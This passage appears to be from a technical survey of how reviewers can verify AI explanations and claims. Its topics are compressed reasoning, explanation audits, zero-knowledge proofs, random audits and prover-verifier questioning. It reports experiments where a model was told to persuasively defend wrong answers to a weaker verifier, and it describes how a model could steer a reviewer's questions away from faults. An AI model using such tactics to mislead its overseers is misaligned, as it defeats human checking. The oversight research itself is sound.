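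The damage varied by method. Zeng and colleagues built a training method to preserve these behaviours, and it shortened the reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks with smaller losses. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the rate of safe responses fell only to 65.0%. Developers therefore need to test more than accuracy after they shorten a model's reasoning. But none of these measures tests whether a particular piece of reasoning supports its answer. The researchers checked 513 of the automated safety judgements against human labels, but this check also assessed the model's behaviour rather than its explanations.

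### Why recovering the answer does not measure support

A common test of a shortened text is whether a model can still produce the right answer from it. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* for questions with one correct answer. They asked Claude Opus, a large model, to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the answer. The rewrites were about a quarter of the original length. A rewrite containing only the answer would pass this test perfectly, but the reviewer would have to reconstruct the whole derivation.

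In their most extreme method, Opus sends Claude Haiku, a smaller model, ten yes-or-no answers (ten bits) instead of an explanation. Haiku attempts a problem and asks ten questions about its solution. Opus answers them with the correct answer available for reference, and Haiku revises its solution. Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a larger model had solved, this corrected 23% to 72% in the easier sets and 7% to 38% in the harder ones.

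Ten bits can convey an answer but almost none of the argument for it. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so ten well-chosen questions could identify any AIME answer without conveying any of the proof. Haiku didn't use the questions this way, and it recovered only 7% of the answers on AIME.

Much of the improvement on the easier problems came from Haiku itself. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19% of the missed GSM8K answers, compared with 23% when Opus answered the questions. In 31% of the successful cases with Opus, every reply was "yes", so the extra round of work was enough for Haiku to find its mistake without Opus pointing it out. In one failure, Opus confirmed each step Haiku asked about, but Haiku had set up the problem wrongly and never asked about the setup.

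When a test checks whether a solver can recover the answer from a shortened explanation, the score depends on both the text and the solver's ability. A capable solver can do well with no explanation. In the study by Ai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B answered 50.3% of the GPQA questions correctly without reasoning and 57.7% with it. If a summary preserves 57% accuracy on such a test, the solver would have achieved most of that accuracy without the summary.

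A model is also a poor substitute for a human reviewer because it can rebuild missing steps much faster than a person can. If a model writes out 168 divisions and concludes that 1,000,003 is prime, this shows that the omitted steps exist, but a person who can make only 30 checks still can't carry them all out.

These tests also usually leave out false conclusions. Griot and colleagues, for example, kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer. Reviewers need protection from explanations that support wrong answers, and a test with only correct answers can't measure that protection. If a summary ends with "so the answer is 12" and the true answer is 15, a model that recovers 12 has read the summary correctly, but this doesn't show whether a reviewer should believe the summary.

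### What can safely go

Much of what language models write can be removed without weakening the support for their conclusions. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) took solutions to grade-school maths problems and added five kinds of true but unnecessary step: exact repetition, paraphrase, splitting one step into many tiny ones, circular reasoning, and irrelevant remarks. They checked 120 of the added steps by hand and found that most were as intended, although 4 of the 30 split steps failed, mainly because the original step was too simple to divide. Existing software for scoring reasoning often failed to distinguish the added steps from necessary ones.

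Lee and Yu then built a program that deletes repetitive or irrelevant steps and merges wordy ones. It compares each step with the previous step and the question, and estimates how much new information the step adds. Across three sets of questions on arithmetic, common sense and science, the program removed 31% to 53% of the tokens while accuracy stayed about the same.

To reduce the risk that a model would simply copy the final answer from the shortened text, they removed the line with the result and had the model work it out again from the remaining steps. Their program also preserved accuracy at much higher rates of compression than random deletion did.

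Hiding the last line doesn't completely solve the problem, because the step before it may already contain the answer, as in "12 boxes at €3 each cost €36". A model that can solve grade-school problems unaided may also fill in a missing step that a human reader couldn't. The experiment gives good evidence that the original text contained a lot of repetition, but it can't show that every deleted step was unnecessary for a person.

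The restoration test separates the easy cases from the doubtful ones. An exact repetition can be deleted safely because the step still appears elsewhere in the explanation. An irrelevant remark can also be deleted because the conclusion never depended on it, and deleting it saves the reviewer time.

Whether to cut the small steps of a calculation is harder to judge. The extra steps add nothing to the logic, but, like the spelled-out rules in the alien-meal experiments, they may save time, because a person can check each one in a few seconds instead of redoing the whole calculation. Software that deletes similar sentences could also remove a second check of the same result, which can look like repetition. Ai and colleagues suggest that such checks may be what allows a model to reject a false claim in its own reasoning.

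None of these five studies asked people to establish a conclusion from a shortened explanation. Where people took part, they checked automated labels or test material. A direct experiment would give reviewers shortened explanations of both true and false conclusions, with the tools and time they would have at work, and record how often they accepted each kind. The prover-verifier experiments at OpenAI came close to this design. An experiment on summaries would also need to compare them with the full explanations, because a summary may omit steps that reviewers need but leave them enough time to check the rest.

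## Auditing explanations by querying the model

Auditors can check an explanation of a model's behavior only against evidence from the model, and companies often keep their models secret. An outside auditor may have only a set of applications, with the decision and explanation for each. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many applications such an auditor needs. The number depends mainly on how many other people each explanation covers.

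### Comparing an explanation with neighbouring decisions

In this framework, an explanation of one decision has two parts: a *region* of inputs that includes the applicant's file, and a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions in that region. If the explanation "low income and two missed payments" means that these features are sufficient for refusal, the region is everyone who has both and the rule is "refuse". LIME and gradient methods also fit the framework. Their rule is a weighted sum, and their region is a small neighbourhood of the file, usually of unstated size. SHAP does not fit, because it is unclear which region and rule its values describe.

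The auditor receives a random sample of files, with the model's decision and explanation for each, and cannot choose the files. The audit then goes as follows:

1. The auditor sets an error threshold γ, for example 10%.
2. For each explanation under test, the auditor finds other files in its region and counts how often the rule and the model disagree.
3. The auditor estimates the *explainability loss*, which is the share of explanations whose rule is wrong on at least γ of the people in their region.

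The audit succeeds if this estimate is accurate with high probability. With γ = 10% and both of the framework's tolerances at 1%, the estimate may be off by up to one percentage point. The audit may also count explanations with error rates between 9.9% and 10.1% as either above or below γ.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe passing an audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust. The audit compares only inputs and outputs, so it cannot test whether the model relies on the factors the explanation cites.

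### Locality and the number of files

The *locality* λ of a set of explanations is the smallest share of the population in any one explanation's region. A bank could avoid all errors by giving each applicant a region that contains nobody else, but the explanation would then reveal only the decision itself.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor can succeed with a number of files proportional to

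1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimate. The method splits the files into two piles and tests the explanations in one pile against the decisions in the other.

They also prove a lower bound. Let ε be the larger tolerance. With the constants from their proof, an auditor who has no more than

1/(2,592 ελᵃ) files, where *a* = 1 − 8ε,

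will fail at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. Both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ when the tolerances are small. The lower bound is a worst case, so a particular bank's explanations may be easier to audit.

A small example shows why the auditor needs several files from the same region. At bank A, every explanation is wrong on 10% of its region. At bank B, half of the explanations are wrong on 20% and the rest are never wrong. If the auditor finds one neighbour per region, 10% of the comparisons fail at both banks, however many regions the auditor tests. If an explanation counts as bad when it is wrong on more than 15% of its region, half of bank B's explanations are bad and none of bank A's are. The proof extends this idea to models that look identical even when the auditor has several files from each region.

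An auditor could estimate the average error alone from far fewer files by pooling single comparisons from different regions. But the average is 10% at both banks, so an applicant at bank B could not use it to find out whether her explanation is one of the bad ones.

### Why small regions are empty

Suppose a region includes everyone who is close to the applicant on every feature, and half of the population is close on each one. If the features are independent, the region contains a quarter of the population when there are two features and about one person in a million when there are 20. Real features are correlated, so regions contain more people than this, but each additional feature still tends to exclude some.

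An explainer could choose larger regions, but its simple rules might then be wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove this for an artificial population spread over three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. With *d* inputs, any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population.

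The table applies that limit to an explanation with a smaller error. The last column uses the earlier calculation that if 30 random cases show no disagreement, the error rate is at most about 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

| Inputs | Largest possible region | Expected neighbours in a million files | Files needed to find 30 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 person in 81 | 12,346 | 2,430 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | 51 | 590,000 |
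| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | 0.0009 | 35 billion |

With 20 inputs, even a bank with a million customers would almost certainly have no one else in the region. The general lower bound is less extreme. For regions of this size and tolerances of 1%, it rules out success with up to about 340 files for ten inputs and 8.4 million for 20.

Short rules are much easier to audit. If 5% of applicants have low income and two missed payments, a random sample of 600 files will include about 30 such applicants, however many other features the files contain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise expect that Anchors, a tool that looks for simple rules covering as many cases as possible, can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns. They expect image explanations to be far too local to audit, but they base this on published examples and did not measure it.

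### One applicant, one explanation

A person who receives one decision and one explanation can't compare them with those for similar cases. She can check that the rule in the explanation gives her own decision, but a made-up explanation passes that test too. In the lower-bound proof, the explainer generates explanations without using the model, so they are the same whatever the model does.

She could learn more by finding others in her region, since one approved applicant with the same income and payment record would disprove the bank's claim. Confirming the claim takes many more people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that even organised groups of users cannot guarantee that explanations are trustworthy when regions are very small, and they recommend an independent auditor with greater access to the model.

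Letting auditors choose the inputs would already help a great deal, because they could put all 30 invented applications inside one region instead of waiting for similar real ones to arrive. The invented applicants must resemble real ones, as with random completions.

### How much the answers can reveal

Auditors who choose the inputs are still limited, because each answer contains only so much information. LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose form of SHAP, vary the input by *masking*, or replacing random sets of features with neutral values. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat the model's replies as communication over a noisy channel, where the message is the list of features that matter and each query delivers a small part of it.

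If *k* of *d* features matter and every combination is equally likely, identifying the right combination takes log₂(*d* choose *k*) bits of information. For ten features out of 100, there are 17.3 trillion combinations, or about 44 bits. Thirty answers of "approve" or "refuse" can form only 2³⁰ different sequences, about 1.07 billion, and the auditor makes one guess for each sequence. So even the best method would name the right ten features at most about 0.006% of the time.

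A numerical score can provide more than one bit per query, depending on the noise. Karakaya and Ercetin define the *capacity* as the most information a query can return on average. They prove that if the explanation requires more bits per query than this, the probability of recovering it exactly falls towards zero as the explanation and the number of queries grow together. The inequality in their proof holds for a real auditor, who can base each query only on earlier replies, but it fails for queries that depend on the hidden answer, which their proof also allows.

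Below capacity, a search through every combination succeeds with probability approaching 1. This result assumes the output is a weighted sum of the unmasked features plus random noise. A weighted sum cannot describe a model whose features interact strongly, and in the experiments errors persisted even without noise.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on the type of explanation. With a capacity of two bits per query, naming five important features out of 100 requires at least 14 queries, while giving each of the 100 features a weight with four bits of precision requires at least 200.

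In a simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, exhaustive search began to succeed near the predicted limit. Regression methods modelled on LIME and KernelSHAP needed more queries. Another experiment used a photograph of an astronaut and a simple function that summed the brightness of the face. With 300 queries, the method located the face when the image had well under 150 segments, but failed as the number of segments approached 300. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute the failure to the information limit. But ordinary regression also struggles when it has as many unknowns as equations, so this experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

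Karakaya and Ercetin note that Rao's limit concerns whether a short, accurate explanation exists, while theirs concerns whether masking can find it. Their limit applies to finding an explanation, not to checking one. If the bank has already told an auditor which ten features matter, the auditor only has to test that list and doesn't have to extract 44 bits from the model.

### Proving that the bank ran the stated method

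Queries are useful only if the bank answers them honestly. It could use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or change the model after the audit. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent both while keeping the model secret.

The bank first publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each applicant, it then supplies the decision, a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed model. If the bank did not, the proof has only a negligible chance of passing.

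LIME's result depends on which nearby inputs it samples, so a bank could try many samples and keep the most flattering explanation. In ExpProof, the bank commits to one random number, the applicant supplies another, and the two together determine the sample. The proof also covers the model's output on every sampled input. To save time, it shows that the weighted sum is close to the best possible fit instead of repeating the fitting.

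Yadav and colleagues tested versions of standard LIME on neural networks. Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 KB. They also tested BorderLIME, which moves to a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This helps when everyone near the applicant gets the same decision, because standard LIME then has no difference in decisions to explain. The table compares the two methods with the same sampling settings.

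| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 min | 4.85 min |
| Time to check it | 0.11 s | 0.30 s |
| Size | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

These figures come from very small networks, with two layers of 16 units each, running on a server with 64 processors. They don't show how much computation a proof would need for a large model.

Unlike consistency checks, ExpProof lets a single applicant verify her explanation without collecting anyone else's. But it proves only that the bank followed the explanation method, not that the method gives a good explanation. LIME may still miss a combination of features that drove the decision. A bank could also train a biased model so that LIME produces harmless-looking explanations of it. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this would require also proving how the bank trained the model.

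### Random audits of typed claims

Another approach is to make the explanation easier to check. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) replaces free text as the basis for a decision with *typed claims*, statements in a fixed format that a program can compare with records. In the paper's simulation, one GPT-4.1 agent, the Trader, proposes financial trades, and another, the Risk Manager, approves or rejects them. Each proposal includes up to four typed claims, which state the purpose of the trade, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and how confident the Trader is. The Risk Manager audits each proposal with probability *q* by checking *B* of its claims, chosen at random.

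Audits are supposed to make lying unprofitable. Suppose a false report earns the Trader *V* if it succeeds and costs *L* if an audit exposes it. If false and honest reports cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when the probability of detection is at least

*V*/(*V* + *L*).

Each setting had five runs of 200 trials. In about half of the trials, the trade was within the limits but close to them. The Risk Manager approved more than 96% of these borderline trades with typed claims, compared with at most about 9% without them. With typed claims, fewer than 1% of all approved trades broke the limits. Much of the difference in approvals arose because the simulation's rules required the Risk Manager to reject borderline proposals that lacked typed claims.

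With *q* = 0.3, checking one claim worked about as well as checking all four. With one check, 0.6% of approved trades broke the limits, compared with 1.0% with four checks. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the threat of a random check keeps the whole report truthful.

Their results don't establish this. With no audits, approvals were just as high and bad approvals were still below 1%. The results also conflict with the deterrence formula. To deter lying, the chance of detection must be at least 33% when *V* = 1 and *L* = 2, and at least 67% when *V* = 2 and *L* = 1. Audits at *q* = 0.3 cannot detect more than 30% of lies, so the formula predicts that lying would be worthwhile in both settings, yet only 0.2% and 0.4% of approved trades broke the limits. Something other than deterrence, perhaps GPT-4.1's own tendency to report accurately, must explain much of the result.

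The single checks never found a fault, while 26% of full audits did. If those faults were false individual claims, random single checks should have found some. Either the Trader behaved differently when the budget was smaller, or some faults show up only when the auditor compares several claims. The study assumed that audits always reveal the truth and did not test free-text explanations or human reviewers.

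The formula is still useful for planning a human audit. Suppose a reviewer has 100 loan decisions, each with four typed claims, and checks one random claim in each of 30 randomly chosen files, which takes the whole ten-minute budget. If a file contains one false claim, the reviewer has a 7.5% chance of catching it, so the penalty must be more than 12 times the gain to deter the lie. Checking all four claims in those 30 files raises the chance to 30% and lowers the required penalty to about 2.3 times the gain, but it takes 40 minutes.

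## Questioning the model within a fixed budget of checks

An auditor who can question a model directly has to choose the questions and decide when enough answers have passed scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a procedure for doing this when one person questions one language model about a single fixed claim. The procedure develops an idea from Zhang and Sedoc's *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (2025), whose guarantees assumed an idealised reviewer and independent rounds. The newer version allows the reviewer to make mistakes, whereas *How to Avoid Debate* treats human judgement as an oracle that a computation can query.

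### One round of questioning

Before the review starts, the reviewer fixes the claim, the records to check it against and the maximum number of rounds. The model then presents its argument, and each round has four steps:

1. *Challenge.* The reviewer asks a question, which may be random or may follow up an earlier answer.
2. *Response.* The model supplies the details.
3. *Check.* The reviewer carries out a prescribed check and records a pass or a fail.
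4. *Update.* A pass raises the *evidence value*, which starts at 1. A fail sets it to 0 and ends the review with a rejection.

The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the rounds run out first, the reviewer rejects the claim, which means only that the evidence did not reach the threshold.

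Suppose that in the earlier conference schedule, Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15. If the organiser draws the requirement that these two sessions must not overlap and compares the times correctly, the check fails whatever the model writes. Asking what the panel is about may help the organiser decide where to look next, but it uses a round and doesn't change the evidence value.

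### Why the threshold limits false acceptance

Two numbers determine how strongly a pass supports the claim. The *false-pass bound* *q* is the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes when the claim is false. The *execution reliability* *c* is the lowest probability that the reviewer executes the check correctly, whatever the model has just written.

A check exposes a false claim if the reviewer executes it correctly and it then fails, which happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*). The probability of a pass is therefore at most

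1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.98, this combined bound is 0.51. It allows for the worst case, in which every check the reviewer gets wrong ends in a pass.

Each pass divides the evidence value by the combined bound of 0.51, which almost doubles it. The value reaches 14.8 after four passes and 29 after five, and the reviewer accepts after the fifth.

Suppose the claim is false and the evidence value is *M*. The next check raises it to *M*/0.51 with probability at most 0.51, and otherwise sets it to 0. Its average after the check is at most 0.51 × *M*/0.51 = *M*, so the evidence value cannot grow on average, however the model adapts its answers. It starts at 1, so its average at the end of the review is at most 1. If a share *p* of reviews of false claims end in acceptance, each with a value of at least 20, they contribute at least 20*p* to that average. So 20*p* ≤ 1, and *p*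 is at most 5%.

The same argument works for any δ and is a case of Ville's inequality, which *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) applies to random samples of ballots. Because of this inequality, the reviewer can look at the evidence after every round and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary test designed for a fixed number of checks.

The evidence value isn't the probability that the claim is true. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 claims are true, and the procedure accepts 86% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The reviewer accepts 86 true claims and 45 false ones, so about a third of the accepted claims are false.

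For a true claim, let *a* be the lowest probability that an honest model answers a question adequately. A round goes well if the model answers adequately and the reviewer executes the check correctly, which has probability at least *ac* given that all earlier rounds went well. If the evidence needs *K* passes to reach the threshold, the reviewer accepts with probability at least

*a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₖ*c*ₖ, with *k* = *K*.

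The rounds don't have to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier rounds. With *a* = 0.99, *c* = 0.98 and five rounds, the product is 86%.

### How long a review can be

More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. The limit on false acceptance therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the range that meets both limits the *effective region*.

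In one example, the reviewer wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. The false-pass bound is 0.2, the model always answers adequately, and execution reliability starts at 98.5% and drops by 0.1 percentage points each round as the reviewer tires. One check could let through up to 21% of false claims, while two would let through at most 4.5%. The guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims is just over 80% after 11 checks and 78% after 12, so any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both targets.

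If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the bounds don't certify any length. The review might still meet both targets in practice, because the bounds assume the worst case.

Long reviews require very reliable people. If a claim must pass 30 checks, a reviewer with 99% reliability is guaranteed to accept only 74% of true claims, even if the model always answers well. Guaranteeing 90% requires 99.65% reliability, or about one mistake in 285 checks. A reviewer could repeat a failed check before rejecting the claim, but would have to recalculate the bounds, because a second chance also makes false claims more likely to pass.

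### Spot checks on a long list

Suppose the conference schedule must meet 200 requirements and violates exactly one. If the organiser draws a requirement uniformly at random each time and never misreads anything, each check has a 1/200 chance of finding the violation. The chance that *n* checks all miss it is (199/200)ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 598. At 20 seconds each, 598 checks take 3 hours and 19 minutes, while checking every requirement once takes 67 minutes.

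Uniform draws are inefficient because they repeat requirements. On average, 598 draws cover only about 190 different ones. An organiser who never draws the same requirement twice needs 190 checks for a 190/200 (95%) chance of finding the conflict, which is only ten fewer than checking all 200. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang et al., 2020) similarly notes that sampling without replacement is more efficient, though it often makes the mathematics harder. With a budget of 30 checks, the organiser finds the conflict 15% of the time without repetition and 14% of the time with it.

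Huang et al. assume that auditors read votes correctly (*c* = 1), but mistakes change the comparison. If the organiser carries out only 90% of checks correctly, reading the full list once still misses the conflict up to 10% of the time, so meeting a 5% target requires some rechecking. Uniform draws can meet the target after 665 passes because they may return to the conflict, but an organiser with this error rate has almost no chance of getting a good schedule through 665 checks.

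Election audits show how many checks a rare fault can require. The margin between the last two candidates in Tasmania's 2016 Senate election was about 0.02% of the ballots. *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016) estimated that an audit with a 5% risk limit would have to inspect roughly 16,000 ballots, even if it found no errors and considered only one alternative result. Such audits can escalate when the sample is inconclusive. *RiLACS* (2021) describes a design in which a wrong result has at least a chosen probability of leading to a full hand count. A bank could similarly send an unconfirmed explanation for a full review.

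A reviewer does not need random sampling when the budget is large enough to check the whole list, as it is for the three facts that make the loan refusal correct. A reviewer who checks all three, and gets each check right 96.6% of the time, accepts a wrong refusal at most 3.4% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

Another option, as with random completions, is to claim less, for example only that fewer than 10% of the requirements fail. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies such guarantees, which require the verifier to reject only data that are more than a set distance from satisfying the claim. This may suit someone estimating a model's error rate, but it doesn't help Lee, because having to be in two rooms at once can be one of the failures the guarantee allows.

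### Freivalds' test

Some tasks allow a random check that catches even a single error half the time. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published one for matrix multiplication. Suppose a model outputs a table *C* as the product of two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and all three have 20 rows and 20 columns. The reviewer picks a random list *t* of 20 zeros and ones, computes *B* times *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If *C* is correct, the two results always match.

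Multiplying *C* by *t* adds up the numbers in each row at the positions where *t* has a one. If just one of the 400 numbers in *C* is wrong, it enters its row's sum half the time, and the results then differ. Several errors in a row could cancel out, but the test still detects a mistake at least half the time. To see why, consider one of the wrong numbers and hold fixed every entry of *t* except the one that determines whether that number is included. Including it changes the error in the row's sum by a nonzero amount, so the error can be zero either with it or without it, but not both.

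Thus *q* = 1/2, however few of the numbers are wrong. Each check takes three multiplications of a table by a list, and *k* checks miss an error with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, as Raskhodnikova (2022) explains in *Randomness in Computing*. For five checks, this limit is about 3%. Recalculating one of the 400 numbers at random would find a single error with probability only 1/400.

The number of passes needed depends on how many of the possible checks would expose the fault. The table assumes error-free execution and a 5% limit on false acceptance.

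| Share of possible checks that expose the fault | Passes needed | Time at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 1 min 40 s |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 9 min 40 s |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 19 min 40 s |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 h 40 min |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 3 h 19 min |

Spot checks therefore save effort only when a fault shows up in many places. A schedule conflict affects one requirement, while a wrong entry in a matrix affects half of all possible tests. Faults in loan explanations can be widespread or rare. Suppose the postcode model refuses 30% of applicants, whatever their finances. The explanation that low income and missed payments force a refusal is then wrong for about 70% of applicants with both, and checking three random cases from this group would expose it about 97% of the time. But if an explanation is wrong for only one of 32,768 possible applicants, the reviewer would need about 98,000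 passes.

The reviewer needs software to run Freivalds' test in the times shown in the table, because each check takes 2,340 additions and multiplications when *A* and *B* are this size. Five checks take 11,700 operations, compared with 15,600 for multiplying *A* and *B* in full. The saving grows with the size of *A* and *B*. If each had 1,000 rows and columns, five checks would take about one sixty-seventh of the work of multiplying them in full.

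### Five small checks or one full check

A full multiplication catches every error if the reviewer executes it correctly, so its false-pass bound is zero. Zhang and colleagues ask whether five of Freivalds' checks could still be safer for a person who makes mistakes. They model execution reliability as

*c* = *f* × e^(−load/*r*).

The factor *f* rises with effort and expertise, up to a maximum of 0.995 in the paper's example. *Load* is how much the person has to read and keep in mind, and *r* rises with expertise, so an expert makes fewer mistakes under the same load.

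In the example, both designs use the same total effort, and the target is to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The table includes results for four and six checks, calculated from the same model.

| Review | False acceptance, at most | True acceptance, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Four Freivalds checks | 6.5% | 92.9% | No |
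| Five Freivalds checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| Six Freivalds checks | 1.7% | 86.6% | No |

Five small checks accept false claims less often than the full check does, because a false claim has to pass all five. A single mistake in the full multiplication may be enough to let a false claim through.

The difference comes from the loads, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They set the load at 0.20 for the full multiplication and between 0.010 and 0.014 for each small check. Effort doesn't affect this comparison, because *f* is at its maximum in both designs, even though each small check gets only a fifth of the total. If the full multiplication had a load of 0.10, the auditor would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones. That would meet both targets and give a better bound on true acceptance than the five checks do.

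The load of the small checks matters just as much. One Freivalds check takes 15% of the arithmetic of a full multiplication. If load were proportional to arithmetic, each check would have a load of 0.03, and five checks would guarantee only 88.7% true acceptance. No number of checks would then meet both targets. But arithmetic may be a poor measure of load, since both designs let the reviewer use the same calculation software. Load would then depend on how hard it is to enter the numbers and read the result, which the example doesn't model separately.

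### Simulations with a language model as the reviewer

Zhang and colleagues also report experiments on a looser form of questioning, *Prover-Verifier Deliberation*, which Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) introduced in *Trust but Verify*. One language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five checkable claims. A second language model, the verifier, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, and the prover may then revise its answer. The researchers count an answer as reliable if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

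The table covers the 198 GPQA Diamond science questions and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder test across many academic fields.

| Test and models (prover / verifier) | Accuracy if accepted unchanged | Accuracy otherwise | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
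| GPQA: GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA: Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
| HLE: Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| HLE: GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

The verifier's approval was informative for the Claude and GPT pairs on GPQA. The Gemini prover gave only eight wrong first answers, which left few errors for a verifier to catch. GPQA is now too easy for testing the strongest models this way. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, where the top score was 95.45% on 1 September 2026.

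On HLE, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers but only 25% of its right ones. The gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Haiku's approval helped identify right answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenges what it partly understands and accepts what it can't evaluate. They also say that a shrinking accuracy gap can warn users about such failures without the correct answers, but Zhang and colleagues point out that calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right.

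In two further tests, Sonnet had the correct GPQA answer but was told to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to stay convincing. The difference could easily be chance. Haiku accepted a higher share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (15%), possibly because those occur on harder questions, while the deliberate ones covered all 198 questions. A prover trained to deceive this verifier might do much better, so these rates don't bound *q*.

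It is also unclear whether the questioning adds much to simpler methods. Sedoc and colleagues compared it with asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and trusting the answer only if all eight responses agreed. Unanimous answers were 91.5% accurate and covered 72% of the questions, while answers that survived questioning were 84.2% accurate and covered 77%. Questioning took about three model calls per question instead of eight. The two methods caught partly different mistakes, and accuracy was 96.3% on the 54% of questions where the answer passed both checks.

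The 84.2% and the 93.5% in the table are for the same pair of models and the same 198 questions. Zhang and colleagues take their GPQA results from the earlier study but do not explain the difference, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

No human took part in these simulations, so the results provide no estimate of *c* for people. The 5% guarantee also doesn't apply to the verifier model, because it had no prescribed checks or evidence threshold.

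### Who supplies the error rates

The theorems take *q* and *c* as given. For Freivalds' test, *q* follows from algebra. For the schedule, *q* comes from the complete list of requirements, which the organiser writes before hearing from the model. If that list leaves out room capacity, a schedule that puts 300 people in a room for 50 can pass every check. In a free-form conversation, nobody knows how likely a question is to expose a false claim, so nobody can measure how much evidence a good answer adds.

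Execution reliability is harder to establish. It must hold after every possible conversation and against every possible model, including one that gives accurate answers in a confusing form. The experiments on how people check explanations measured averages, which can hide such cases. Suppose a reviewer running five Freivalds checks assumes a reliability of 99%, but the way the model presents its answers lowers reliability to 60%. The false acceptance rate could then reach 17%, although the reviewer would calculate about 3%.

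The guarantee also covers only one review of one fixed claim. As with random completions, each resubmission gives a false claim another chance to pass, so a reviewer who expects many revisions needs a stricter threshold from the start.

Zhang and colleagues exclude claims with no definite truth value and tasks that concern how a program behaves on every input. The second group includes most sufficiency claims.

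### When the model's answers steer the questions

A reviewer naturally follows up on the model's answers, and a model can exploit this. If the conflict in the schedule is in the afternoon, the model can keep drawing attention to the morning, where every check will pass. An organiser who counts these checks as random draws from the whole list will overestimate the evidence that the schedule has no conflicts.

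Zhang and colleagues solve this by reserving a share of the questions for random checks. Before each round, the organiser fixes the probability λ of drawing a question from the complete list, and otherwise asks a follow-up based on the conversation. If a random check exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ, the false-pass bound for the round is 1 − λρ, even if the follow-up questions expose nothing. Every pass therefore counts as the same small amount of evidence, however the organiser chose the question.

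The method is valid but slow. In the example, a schedule has 100 requirements and the organiser executes 90% of checks correctly. If every question is random, accepting the schedule at the 5% level takes 332 passes. If only one question in five is random, it takes 1,663, of which about 333 are random on average. The other 1,330 may lead the organiser to a conflict, but they don't reduce the number of random checks needed. Both totals far exceed the 20 rounds allowed, so the organiser could never accept the schedule, even if it had no conflicts.

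It is therefore an open question whether the conversation itself is useful. Freivalds' test, for instance, works on a table that the model submits once, with no dialogue. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would give people the same claims, tools and total time under three conditions: one full check, small checks with all the evidence laid out in advance, and small checks with evidence supplied on request. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the benefit of splitting up the work, and comparing the last two would measure the benefit of being able to ask for evidence.

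## Debate between two models before a human judge

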